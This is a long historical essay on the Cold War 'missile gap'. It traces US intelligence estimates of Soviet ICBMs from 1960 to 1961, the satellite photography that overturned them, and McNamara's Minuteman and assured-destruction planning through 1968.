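Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a new effort to find the Soviet missiles. Until then, the equivalent of ten to twelve full-time CIA researchers had worked on ICBM deployment. In April 1960 the agency set up a task force of about 30 analysts under Proctor. His deputy was Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile research branch.

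The agencies also had to deal with a long list of suspected launch sites that Air Force intelligence had kept largely to itself. The committee that handled missile intelligence for all the agencies had an Air Force officer as chairman, Colonel Earl McFarland. He had to make a formal request for the evidence to his own service. When it arrived, the committee's analysts sorted about 95 places into groups:

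- One was a confirmed site: Tyura Tam, the test range.
- None was a probable site.
- Four were possible sites: Kapustin Yar, Plesetsk, Polyarnyy Ural and Ust'-Ukhta.
- Twelve they could not decide.
- The rest, nearly 80, they judged doubtful or ruled out.

In the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a member of the follow-up group recalls that officers from the three services, CIA and NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, met almost daily in the late summer and early autumn and reviewed about six locations a day. He also recalls that an earlier group had already told Dulles in April that Tyura Tam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. That finding contradicted an estimate, only two months old, of 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960.

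A fruitless search for launch sites is strong evidence against a large force, even when each site is hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American intelligence had one chance in five of spotting any particular site. If there was only one site, the analysts would miss it 80 per cent of the time, so they would learn little from finding nothing. If there were 20 sites, the chance of missing them all would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent.

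The calculation assumes that the analysts had a separate chance of finding each site. If Soviet builders had put all 20 in regions that no U-2 had photographed, one gap in coverage could have hidden all of them. The Air Force argued along these lines, and large areas of the country were unphotographed. But a big programme should have left other signs. Inlow estimated from American experience that building the "substantial" force of 500 missiles on the schedule in the estimates would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, along with many factories. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could explain away the missing launch sites, but not the lack of signs of such an effort.

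On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which was due to fly over Plesetsk. Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union, and the analysts lost their best means of checking the list.

### The estimate of August 1960

The agencies issued a new estimate on 1 August, NIE 11-8-60, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. It contains 36 dissenting footnotes. The agencies reported that they could not positively identify any operational launch site or any training of ICBM troops. They also stopped using the requirement calculation as a guide to Soviet plans, because small changes in its assumptions changed the result too much.

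In its place they drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, A, B and C, and each chief said which he thought closest to the truth. Dulles chose A, the Air Force B, and the Army and Navy C. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Secretary of Defense's representative placed the Soviet programme between A and B. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the figures for mid-1961 that went with the three choices:

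| Position | Mid-1961, estimated in February 1960 | Mid-1961, estimated in August 1960 | Mid-1963, estimated in August 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | About 140 | 50 | 200 |
| Director of Central Intelligence | 140 to 200 (agreed range) | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | 700 |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 91 |

All of these officials knew that the search for launch sites had failed. The Army and Navy cut their figure for mid-1961 by almost two-thirds, Dulles kept his about the same, and the Air Force raised its own. The gap between the lowest and highest service estimates for mid-1961 grew from about 45 missiles in February to 150 in August.

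The Army's intelligence chief, the most sceptical on the Board, justified his lower estimate by arguing that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that setting it aside as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. He saw no proof that the Soviet Union had built more ICBMs than its test programme needed, and he believed that on 1 January 1960 it could have launched only a few in an emergency, probably from test facilities. Even so, he thought it "prudent", for planning purposes, to assume that the first ten had been in service on that date. His figure of 50 for mid-1961 was still about twelve times the actual number.

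### What Kennedy knew

Kennedy, by then the Democratic presidential candidate, made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 campaign. The intelligence agencies had never published their estimates, which did not compare Soviet and American forces. Howard Stoertz argued in a 1968 review for CIA that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, although the administration's defenders and critics both cited the estimates' conclusions in public.

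Dulles briefed Kennedy during the campaign. A letter discussed in Day's *Of myths and missiles* indicates that the briefing was detailed and covered the missile gap. Day suggests comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefing to see whether he toned down his claims. If Dulles passed on the agencies' figures, Kennedy heard that the Soviet Union would probably have about 150 ICBMs ready by mid-1961. He may also have heard that the Air Force expected more and that the Army and Navy expected far fewer.

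The NSA analyst, who had spent the year looking for those missiles, later wrote that Kennedy was merely reflecting the official estimates. That is fair for predictions of future Soviet strength. The estimates would not have supported a claim that the Soviet Union already had a large missile force, because in August 1960 the agencies still credited it with only about ten operational ICBMs at the start of the year. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) lists the public's mistaken belief in a missile gap among the influences on an exceedingly close election, but many things could have tipped the result, and it is hard to show that this belief did.

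### The British estimates

British intelligence had raw evidence on Soviet missiles very similar to that of the Americans but estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately between 1957 and 1961. The historian Huw Dylan partly credits Britain's Joint Intelligence Bureau, which began with mapping and targeting and later took on economic and scientific intelligence. According to Reviews in History's *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*, he argues that the bureau outperformed its American counterparts on the missile gap.

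For most of the same period, the British were poor judges of the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kinds that could threaten Britain, so they did not simply have a better method. British and American analysts differed mainly in the assumptions they brought to the evidence, so the American figures cannot have followed from the evidence alone.

Britain was not building an ICBM force, so no British service needed a large Soviet one to justify its own. Either different assumptions or different interests could therefore explain the lower British estimate, and the comparison does not establish which one does.

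### Thin evidence or institutional interest

Some of the best evidence that the estimates were honest mistakes comes from Sherman Kent. In February 1961 he dictated a note for Dulles to use in briefing Congress, but CIA never issued it. He wrote that the agencies stood on "reasonably firm ground" when they described the missile's range, accuracy and warhead, because they could monitor nearly every successful test. On production and deployment, the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal". The analysts would have preferred to give no numbers for these, but did so because the ICBM was the one threat to American security that nobody could counter.

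The agencies could also have given a much wider range, but Kent treated the choice as one between giving numbers and keeping silent. Nothing the agencies knew in February 1960 ruled out 10 or 20 Soviet missiles on launcher in mid-1961, yet their range started at 140. It reflected their uncertainty about whether Moscow was using one factory or two, but not their larger uncertainty about whether it wanted many SS-6s at all.

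The analysts sought outside criticism. CIA consulted about 40 advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, and the Hyland panel's engineers, who had no part in writing the estimates, also expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6. Continued test flights, the strongest evidence available, suggested that it would. Parkinson and Potter, writing for CIA, call the result an analytical mistake based on the best evidence of the time.

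The pattern of dissents suggests that service interests played a part. In February 1960 the Air Force's intelligence chief gave high estimates for almost everything that an air force might have to match or shoot down. He expected 200 Soviet heavy bombers in mid-1964, against the majority's 120, and thought the Soviet Union would probably have a bomber capable of supersonic dashes by 1962 and might have a few nuclear-powered ones by 1964. The Army's intelligence chief expected 75 heavy bombers. He pointed out that production of the Bison had fallen since 1957, and that the majority had written that Moscow no longer saw building more of its existing bombers as the answer. Parkinson and Potter conclude that the footnotes of August 1960 served the short-term interests of the individual services.

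Institutional interests explain why the services' estimates differed much better than they explain why all of them were too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its figure for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times too high. The State Department had none to buy either, and it leaned towards the high end of the range. The Army and Navy had reason to doubt a case for more Air Force missiles, but their estimates were also too high. All of them assumed that Moscow would build its new weapon in large numbers, as analysts had assumed with the Bison bomber, and that the Soviet programme would resemble the American one.

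The dissents do not prove bad faith either. An officer who had spent his career in strategic bombing might sincerely believe that any serious rival would seek the superiority he would want himself, and he would have written the same footnotes as an officer acting in bad faith. The way the Air Force revised its estimates is more revealing than the estimates themselves. After a re-examination of the evidence found no launch sites, the Air Force raised its estimate for 1963 from 640 to 700. Stoertz noted that it was still dissenting on the high side after the other agencies had corrected their estimates in 1961.

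## Satellite photographs end the missile gap and the build-up goes ahead, 1960–1962

In August 1960 the American intelligence agencies disagreed over whether the Soviet Union would have 50 or 200 ICBM launchers ready by the middle of 1961. In September 1961 every agency but one put the number at 10 to 25. The estimate fell mainly because of photographs from a new satellite. Analysts could interpret them because they knew from the Soviet test range what a launch pad looked like and had learned that Soviet engineers were testing a new missile. Over the same months the Kennedy administration decided how many missiles the United States should build, and the number it chose did not fall with the estimate.

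### What the U-2 had and had not photographed

U-2s made 24 flights over the Soviet Union, by Bird and Bird's count. On 5 August 1957 one of them, following a railway line across Kazakhstan, photographed the test range at Tyura Tam in the distance, three weeks before the Soviet Union first announced an ICBM test. Another flew directly over the range on 28 August. The aircraft also photographed Kapustin Yar, the test centre for shorter-range missiles. They covered much less of the territory where the Soviet Union might deploy operational missiles, and Eisenhower allowed no flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The Soviet Union had protested vigorously, and some of his officials hoped for an arms control agreement.

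Powers's flight of May 1960 might have settled the matter. According to Parkinson and Potter, he was due to photograph Tyura Tam, the northern port of Severodvinsk, and suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. They believe his film would have shown launch facilities at both suspected sites. Analysts could then have compared Yur'ya with the newest pads at Tyura Tam and seen that both were meant for a second-generation missile. That would have undermined the estimates' premise that Moscow would deploy its first ICBM in large numbers.

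### The first satellite film

Eisenhower had approved CORONA, a secret CIA programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, in February 1958. After repeated failures, a test satellite worked on 10 August 1960, and a week later Discoverer XIV went up with a camera and 20 pounds of film. An American aircraft caught the returning capsule in the air as it came down by parachute. The capsule held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together.

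The satellite pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and the August film gave no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. The next successful mission, in December, brought back the first satellite photographs of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk, and the CIA's missile task force wrote a report on them.

For this problem, wide coverage was more useful than sharp detail. A U-2 could check a suspected site, but the analysts needed to show that there was no large missile force anywhere, which Bird and Bird describe as proving a negative. Each satellite mission shrank the unphotographed regions that the Air Force had pointed to whenever a search found no missiles.

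### The test range as a key

The analysts also needed to know what Soviet launch facilities looked like, and they learned this from the ones at Tyura Tam. An annex to the June 1961 estimate, published as CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), describes two kinds there. Areas A and B were massive and took about two years each to build, and trains carried the missile to the pad. The Soviets began Area C, a pair of simpler pads, in the second half of 1959. The missile and some of its ground equipment probably reached these pads by road.

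The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas and needed rail access. Its liquid propellants could not stay in the missile for long, so each site had to hold at least five large rail tank cars' worth per missile. Technicians had to assemble and check parts of the missile on site, in permanent buildings with heavy lifting equipment. A simple launch pad reached by road therefore suggested a different missile.

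In June 1961 the analysts were not yet sure of this. They had three readings of the activity at Tyura Tam:

- Soviet engineers had finished the missile first and designed its operational launch pads afterwards, so that hardly any missiles were in the field before early 1961.
- They had developed the missile and its rail-served sites together, and had been adding launchers steadily since early 1960.
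- They had deployed a few missiles at rail-served sites in 1960 and were about to deploy many more of the same missile on the simpler pads.

These readings implied very different forces, and the evidence from the range did not show which was correct. Proof that Area C belonged to a new missile settled the question.

Some of that proof came from a disaster at the Tyura Tam missile range. On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash the day before. Analysts then noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying into the Tyura Tam area from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, a city with a large missile factory. The range launched nothing for three months. Over the following months secret informants reported an explosion there that had killed or injured hundreds of people, and the analysts concluded that a new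 type of ICBM had blown up before its first flight.

About 80 per cent of the Soviet missiles launched between mid-1957 and mid-1960 flew successfully, but when testing resumed in 1961, only six of the ten fired by the end of April reached the target area. The June annex offers several explanations, including inexperienced crews, redesigned parts and a new missile. By September the agencies could tell the missile types apart. Of the 39 launches since January, 13 used the SS-6 or space rockets based on it, and all but one succeeded. The other 26 used new vehicles, and about half failed.

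Satellite photographs taken in June and July 1961 then showed launch sites under construction in the field. In the September estimate, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies identified three with confidence: Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, north-east of Moscow, and Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. They thought Kostroma was possibly a fourth. The pads stood in pairs, served by road, and closely resembled Area C. The photographs of Yur'ya, the most advanced site, showed eight launchers in four pairs. The agencies judged from its progress that construction had begun in the autumn of 1959 and would finish early in 1962.

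If those pads were for the new missile, the sites could not add to the Soviet force until the missile was ready, which the agencies expected in the second half of 1962. The photographs therefore implied that the Soviet Union did not yet have a missile force, although they proved it was building one.

### What Penkovsky added

Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, an officer of Soviet military intelligence, offered his services to the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report that the CIA circulated on 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme when there was practically none. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because so much of its economy served the effort.

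His report gave the analysts an account of what Soviet leaders intended, which photographs could not provide. Parkinson and Potter write that it weakened the assumption behind every previous projection, that the SS-6 would be widely deployed, but was not enough by itself to close the gap. It was one man's word, and the estimate the agencies approved three weeks later still gave the Soviet Union 50 to 100 launchers. But the report shook Inlow, of the CIA's missile task force, who remarked that after three years of urgent collection the evidence of production, deployment and training "really hadn't been much".

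### The estimates from August 1960 to September 1961

The agencies revised their figures twice in fourteen months, and in the June 1961 estimate four groups of agencies still gave four different answers:

| Estimate | Position | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | Lowest to highest | 50 to 200 | 200 to 700 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100 to 200 |
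| | Main text | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| | State Department | 75 to 125 | 200 to 450 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | Main text | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

(The September figures of 10 to 25 are for the time of writing, a few months after mid-1961.)

The Army and Navy estimates of the Soviet missile force were already close to the truth by June, before the decisive photographs. The Hyland panel of outside specialists, which two years earlier had expected 400 to 500 Soviet missiles, heard the new evidence in early September. It concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational pads, too few for a first strike on the United States.

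The analysts based the September forecast for mid-1963 on construction sites, instead of working forward from a hypothetical factory as they had in 1960. For the low figure, they assumed that six complexes were under construction and that two more would be started by the end of the year. With eight launchers at each complex and about ten launchers already in service, the total was 74. For the high figure, they assumed eight complexes under construction, four more started by December and 25 launchers in service, for a total of 121. The published range was 75 to 125, and the actual number was 91.

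The agencies had seen four such complexes, counting Kostroma, and believed that they had good coverage of a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so it was reasonable to allow for six to eight. Two of the sites they had found, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, had never been on any list of suspected sites, and many places on the lists held nothing.

### Why the Air Force still disagreed

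Air Force intelligence had cut its forecast for mid-1963 by more than half since June, but it still expected twice as many launchers as the top of the agreed range. Its chief gave several reasons in the September estimate. The SS-6 had been fit for service for over 18 months and had an excellent test record, so he thought it likely that Moscow had already deployed a substantial number. Soviet crews were still test-firing it. Engineers could adapt the simpler pads to take it, which would make the new sites dangerous sooner. And the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated that it had a substantial ICBM force. (Another reason remains secret.)

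The argument about the pads was the most serious. The other agencies agreed that adapting them was technically possible, but it would have meant redesigning much of the equipment for checking, lifting and fuelling the missile. Soviet planners would have done that only if they had expected well in advance that the new missile would be long delayed.

The argument from foreign policy was much weaker. Khrushchev made his missile claims to strengthen his threats over Berlin, so an analyst who took the threats as evidence of the missiles was drawing the conclusion Khrushchev hoped Western governments would draw.

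### Why Moscow deployed so few

The agencies now traced the small Soviet force to Moscow's decision, in about 1958, to wait for a successor to the SS-6. Soviet engineers had designed the SS-6 when their warheads were still heavy, so it had to be huge. It was a successful rocket and remained the main booster of the Soviet space programme, but it did not suit protected sites, and the agencies estimated that a crew would need about 16 hours to prepare a second missile on the same pad. The version tested before 1960 had a range of about 5,000 nautical miles, so it could cover most of the United States only from the north-western Soviet Union or the Soviet Far East.

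All four SS-6 launchers that entered service were at Plesetsk. Soviet engineers already had two second-generation missiles in development. The SS-7, which had exploded in October 1960, was smaller than the SS-6 and used propellants that could stay in the missile, so it needed far less ground equipment.

In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. Most were in the western Soviet Union, within reach of NATO targets in Europe. These missiles gave Khrushchev's boasts some basis, but most of his ability to attack the United States itself lay in bombers and submarines.

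### How the news came out

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, accidentally disclosed the conclusion within a month of taking office. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview for a television history, he recalled that his press aide had persuaded him to meet reporters in February 1961 and that he thought the session was off the record. When they asked about the missile gap, he said that there was one, but that it favoured the United States. The reporters rushed out, an evening paper announced that he had found no missile gap, and Republicans called, perhaps in jest, for the election to be held again.

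McNamara remembered reaching this view by preferring the CIA's estimate to the Air Force's, but the record does not fully support him. The current estimate in February 1961 was the one from August 1960, in which the Director of Central Intelligence forecast 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. The United States had 42 ICBMs at that date, 36 Atlas and 6 Titan, so the CIA's forecast implied an ICBM gap in Moscow's favour. McNamara's view was better founded if he was counting every kind of weapon. He put the American total at about 6,000 warheads, most of them carried by bombers, against 300 for the Soviet Union. He also said that there was no central director of intelligence at the time, though Allen Dulles held that post.

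The September estimate stayed secret for four days, until Joseph Alsop reported in his column on 25 September that the government had cut its highest figure for Soviet ICBMs to "well under 50".

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made the official announcement on 21 October in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that the forces the United States would have left after a surprise attack were at least as large as those the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Albert Wohlstetter had argued for measuring strength this way. Gilpatric did not mention satellites, but he made clear that secrecy no longer hid the size of the Soviet force. He was speaking during the Berlin crisis, and the administration wanted Khrushchev to know that his bluff had failed.

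### From Eisenhower's programme to Kennedy's

Washington was buying Minuteman, a small solid-fuelled ICBM that could be kept in a concrete silo, and Polaris, which submarines could fire from under water. Both were far harder to destroy than bombers on an airfield. Eisenhower's last programme is usually put at about 540 Minuteman, 90 of them on railway cars, and 19 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for 10 more submarines and more Minuteman in silos, and doubled the capacity of the Minuteman factories.

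In September McNamara proposed a programme running to 1967. The National Security Archive's copy, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), is dated 23 September, two days after the new intelligence estimate.

| Programme | Minuteman | Polaris submarines | Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, January 1961 | about 540 | 19 | 304 |
| On order or committed, November 1961 | 600 | 29 | 464 |
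| McNamara's proposal for 1967 | 1,000 (100 mobile) | 41 | 656 |
| The services' proposals for 1967 | 2,600 (300 mobile) | 45 | 720 |
| Force eventually built | 1,000 | 41 | 656 |

McNamara wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that these forces should be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then strike back at bomber bases, missile sites and other military targets, while keeping enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. He rejected a smaller force that could only retaliate against cities, because it would not limit the damage if deterrence failed and would do little to protect allies. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because he thought this was almost certainly impossible and that attempting it might provoke an arms race.

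His staff then estimated how much each force would destroy under optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions about how many American weapons would survive, work and reach their targets. These are the percentages for 1967:

| Target | McNamara's force, median | Services' force, median | McNamara's force, pessimistic | Services' force, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and industrial floor space | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
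| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| ICBMs in silos | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

McNamara concluded that the services' extra missiles and aircraft would add little and were not worth about $10 billion over five years. The figures fully support his conclusion for cities. For unprotected missile sites, they support it only if the war went roughly as expected, because in the pessimistic case the larger force destroyed more than twice as many sites.

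Uncertainty about the Soviet force affected the calculation through the list of targets. For 1967 the planners assumed 200 aim points in cities and between 400 and 1,100 Soviet missiles in silos, which were the largest and most variable item on the list. McNamara wrote that there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening their sites, but that planners had to allow for it because it would be such a logical step.

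### Why the build-up outlived the gap

Kennedy's increases of March 1961 can be explained by the agencies' main forecast, which was still that the Soviet Union would have about 150 launchers within months. The later increase from 600 Minuteman missiles and 29 submarines to 1,000 and 41 needs another explanation, because the administration planned it after the estimate had collapsed.

McNamara's draft did not fully reflect that collapse. It credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 operational launchers, more than the agencies' new figure, and repeated their June forecast of 200 to 400 for mid-1964. On 13 November Kennedy's advisers sent him their joint view of the defence budget. The document is catalogued under the name of his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, although it refers to Taylor in the third person. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* reports that everyone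 who had reviewed McNamara's analysis agreed that the country did not need more than he proposed. Most thought that his figures "exceed requirements that can be justified on purely military grounds", particularly in the light of the newer intelligence. The advisers asked whether 29 submarines threatening about 150 Soviet cities would deter as well as 41 threatening 200. They also asked whether the build-up might lead Moscow to enlarge its own forces, but admitted that they could not answer with any confidence.

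One explanation is that Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and cutting the programme would have meant admitting that the gap had never existed. In the November memorandum, even advisers who wanted a smaller build-up warned that McNamara's proposals, or anything lower, might require a major effort to change a widespread belief that security required ever more missiles. They added that the public would be hearing for the first time that the programme should slow down. But the campaign explains why Kennedy expanded the force better than it explains the size of the expansion. He could have claimed to have closed the gap with 600 Minuteman missiles and 29 submarines, both above Eisenhower's plans.

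The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara recalled driving with Kennedy and the commander of SAC at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in 1962. The general began a sentence with "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen", and Kennedy stopped him to ask whether he had heard correctly. McNamara said that the Air Force chief had reduced that number to 3,000 and that he himself had recommended 1,000. For the 1963 budget alone, the Air Force wanted 600 more Minuteman missiles in silos, while McNamara wanted 100. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS*, a reply to McNamara's plan, LeMay (1961), the Air Force chief of staff, told the Secretary of the Air Force that cuts so far below the services' recommendations were "not justified".

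The other services gave the Air Force little support. The Army and Navy chiefs recommended 100 Minuteman in silos for 1963, the same as McNamara. The Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles and no Skybolts, the Air Force's planned air-launched missile. The Air Force asked for 92 Skybolts and no Polaris. McNamara could refuse part of what each service wanted, but none of them would have supported a programme smaller than they had all recommended.

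McNamara recalled that Congress also pressed him constantly to buy more strategic weapons, and that he had to keep repeating that the country already had more than it needed. He had reason to stress this pressure, because he was criticised for buying too many missiles. But Congress had voted extra money for bombers during the bomber gap, so the risk that it would do something similar again was real.

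McNamara himself gave most weight to hedging. He said in the interview that missiles took five to seven years to go from order to deployment, so he had to plan against whatever the Soviet Union might have by then. He based the figure of 1,000 on what he called the "most probable worst case". He believed that Carl Kaysen, of the National Security Council staff, had started from the most probable case and arrived at perhaps 400. Kaysen "may well have been right", he added, but a Secretary of Defense should not plan on the most probable case.

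McNamara's 1961 memorandum gives a different account of lead times. He was expanding the Minuteman factories to make more than 60 missiles a month, and he wrote that once this was done, a new missile in a silo would take about 26 months from order to service. He presented this spare capacity as the hedge against a Soviet force larger than the worst estimate. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made a similar case in August in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara* (Lemnitzer, 1961). He valued the Minuteman for its potential for rapid expansion and wanted to keep the production base. McNamara had also checked the programme against the Air Force's forecast of 850 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964, when the United States would have 849, only 600 of them Minuteman.

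So 600 Minuteman missiles were already enough to meet the most pessimistic estimate for 1964, and the factories could build more if there were surprises after that. The other 400 were extra insurance. There was some justification for them, since an emergency order would itself have been alarming and the Soviet force did grow rapidly later in the decade. But nobody in 1961 could show that the extra insurance should be 400 missiles rather than 100 or 1,000.

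The remaining explanation is bargaining, which the Australian strategist Desmond Ball made central to *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press), the standard study of these decisions. Ball attributes the build-up at least as much to political and bureaucratic pressures as to strategic calculation. The calculations left plenty of room for these pressures, because a planner who could choose how much damage was enough to deter could justify a wide range of forces. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen asked whether a threat to destroy 20, 25, 30 or 40 per cent of Soviet industry was enough, and said that such questions were very difficult to answer.

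If the American requirement had been calculated from the size of the Soviet force, it should have fallen when the estimate of that force fell. Between June and September 1961 the forecast of Soviet strength for mid-1963 dropped by about half, but the planned American totals ended at the levels in McNamara's draft. The only change was that missiles in silos replaced the 100 mobile Minuteman, which his colleagues thought poor value at nearly $1 billion. This would fit a compromise between the Air Force, Congress and the White House staff, but McNamara was planning for 1967, and a low Soviet count in 1961 did not guarantee a low one six years later. The November memorandum makes a compromise the more likely explanation, because it shows that people who had read McNamara's analysis closely and accepted its logic thought it justified a smaller force than the one Kennedy approved.

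The administration kept to the number of Minuteman missiles it had chosen. A later State Department record shows the Joint Chiefs still complaining that McNamara's Minuteman figures did not reflect their recommendation. For the fiscal 1968 budget, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* again recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but now proposed that 400 of them carry several warheads each.

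## McNamara's planning against a greater-than-expected threat, 1962–1968

When Robert McNamara set the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles in 1961, he had no rule to show that 1,000 was enough, and the services went on asking for more. William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised him, recalled in a 1996 interview that McNamara kept asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara and his staff answered by making some arbitrary assumptions about how much of the Soviet Union the United States should be able to destroy in retaliation. This standard, called assured destruction, gave McNamara a reason to refuse more missiles. From 1965 he also tested the planned force against a larger Soviet threat than he expected, and the results gave him a reason to put many more warheads on the missiles he had.

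### How much destruction was enough

McNamara sent the President a draft memorandum on strategic forces each year as part of the defence budget process. In one of these, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he gave nuclear forces two purposes. Assured destruction meant the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as societies even after a well-executed surprise attack. Damage limitation meant reducing the harm to Americans if war came, by hitting Soviet weapons before launch, shooting down bombers and missiles, or sheltering the population. Assured destruction came first, and McNamara wanted it met in full. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much damage would deter Moscow, but thought that killing a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry should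 be enough.

The working standard later settled at 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis work from 1965 to 1969, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described it in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) as a judgment that McNamara had reached and that the President and Congress had accepted. According to the calculations in a State Department note on the book, 100 one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet targets would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21 and 72 per cent. Each warhead beyond that added much less, presumably because the largest cities had already been hit, so the standard was close to the point where more weapons stopped making much difference.

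Any force beyond that had to be justified by its ability to limit damage, and McNamara had strong arguments against spending for that purpose. The following year's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans under the existing programme. The most expensive defence it examined against the expected Soviet force would cost $35.7 billion over ten years and reduce deaths to between 50 and 80 million. If the Soviet Union responded by enlarging its forces, a defence of the same size would leave 75 to 100 million dead. McNamara rejected the Army's proposal to deploy Nike-X, a missile defence system with an investment cost of $15.7 billion, and kept the system in development.

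The services requested $50.5 billion for 1967 to 1971, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. Whether to add 200 Minuteman missiles had been one of the main issues in the previous year's budget, but in 1965 the Air Force agreed that 1,000 were adequate against the Soviet force in the intelligence estimates. It now asked for a bigger missile to replace some of them.

However, McNamara wrote that the country had to have its assured-destruction capability whatever the cost or difficulty. The level of damage was fixed, but the American force needed to inflict it depended on the size and quality of the Soviet force. If the capability had to survive every Soviet force that might appear, how much the United States bought would depend on which Soviet forces planners considered possible.

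### The expected threat and the larger one

McNamara's staff began with the Soviet force in the latest National Intelligence Estimates. In 1965 these showed 224 Soviet ICBM launchers, rising to between 500 and 800 by mid-1970, compared with 1,054 American ones. The planners assumed that the Soviet Union would launch a well-coordinated surprise first strike and aim every available missile at American strategic forces. More than half of the American force would still survive, and the missiles alone could inflict the required damage, so the approved programme was already sufficient against the expected threat.

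The second test was whether this would still be true if the Soviet force turned out much better than the estimates projected. McNamara told President Johnson that "this year" he had given special attention to such threats, and the November 1965 memorandum has a section on a "higher than expected" Soviet threat. Pentagon officials may have used the expression earlier, but McNamara presented the analysis as new.

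In 1961 McNamara had checked his programme against the Air Force's high forecast, which Air Force intelligence believed. In 1965, however, he was testing against a force that he said he had no reason to think the Soviet Union would deploy in the next five to ten years. He included it because it was within Soviet technical capabilities and its effect would be so serious, and he made clear that it was a worst-case estimate of capability.

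The planners started with the high end of the intelligence estimates, 800 Soviet ICBMs by 1972, then made pessimistic assumptions about the missiles' accuracy, warhead power and reliability. They also allowed for some Minuteman silos being weaker than designed. Even under these assumptions, the Soviet Union could not undermine assured destruction without better technology or many more missiles than the high estimate.

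That first stage showed that an attacker could disable many Minuteman missiles by destroying a few launch control centres, since each centre ran a group of missiles. In a calculation for July 1968, the Soviet attack disabled over 500 Minuteman this way. McNamara had already approved money to develop and buy an airborne control centre from which crews could launch the surviving missiles.

At the second stage, the planners assumed that the Soviet Union had multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. They assumed these would be carried on the SS-9, a large new ICBM with a payload of 9,000 to 11,000 pounds. If half the warheads landed within 1,200 feet of their targets, a force of MIRVed SS-9s could destroy America's land-based missiles, but a modest loss of accuracy would leave many of those missiles intact.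 Submarines at sea were unaffected.

The last stage added a large Soviet defence against ballistic missiles. MIRVs and missile defence were much more dangerous together than apart, because Soviet MIRVs would destroy most of the Minuteman force on the ground and leave the interceptors to deal mainly with submarine-launched Polaris missiles. The Navy planned to keep about 370 of its 656 Polaris missiles, or 56 per cent, on station. The Soviet defence in this case could engage 3,000 targets by the middle of 1973, roughly eight for every Polaris missile on station.

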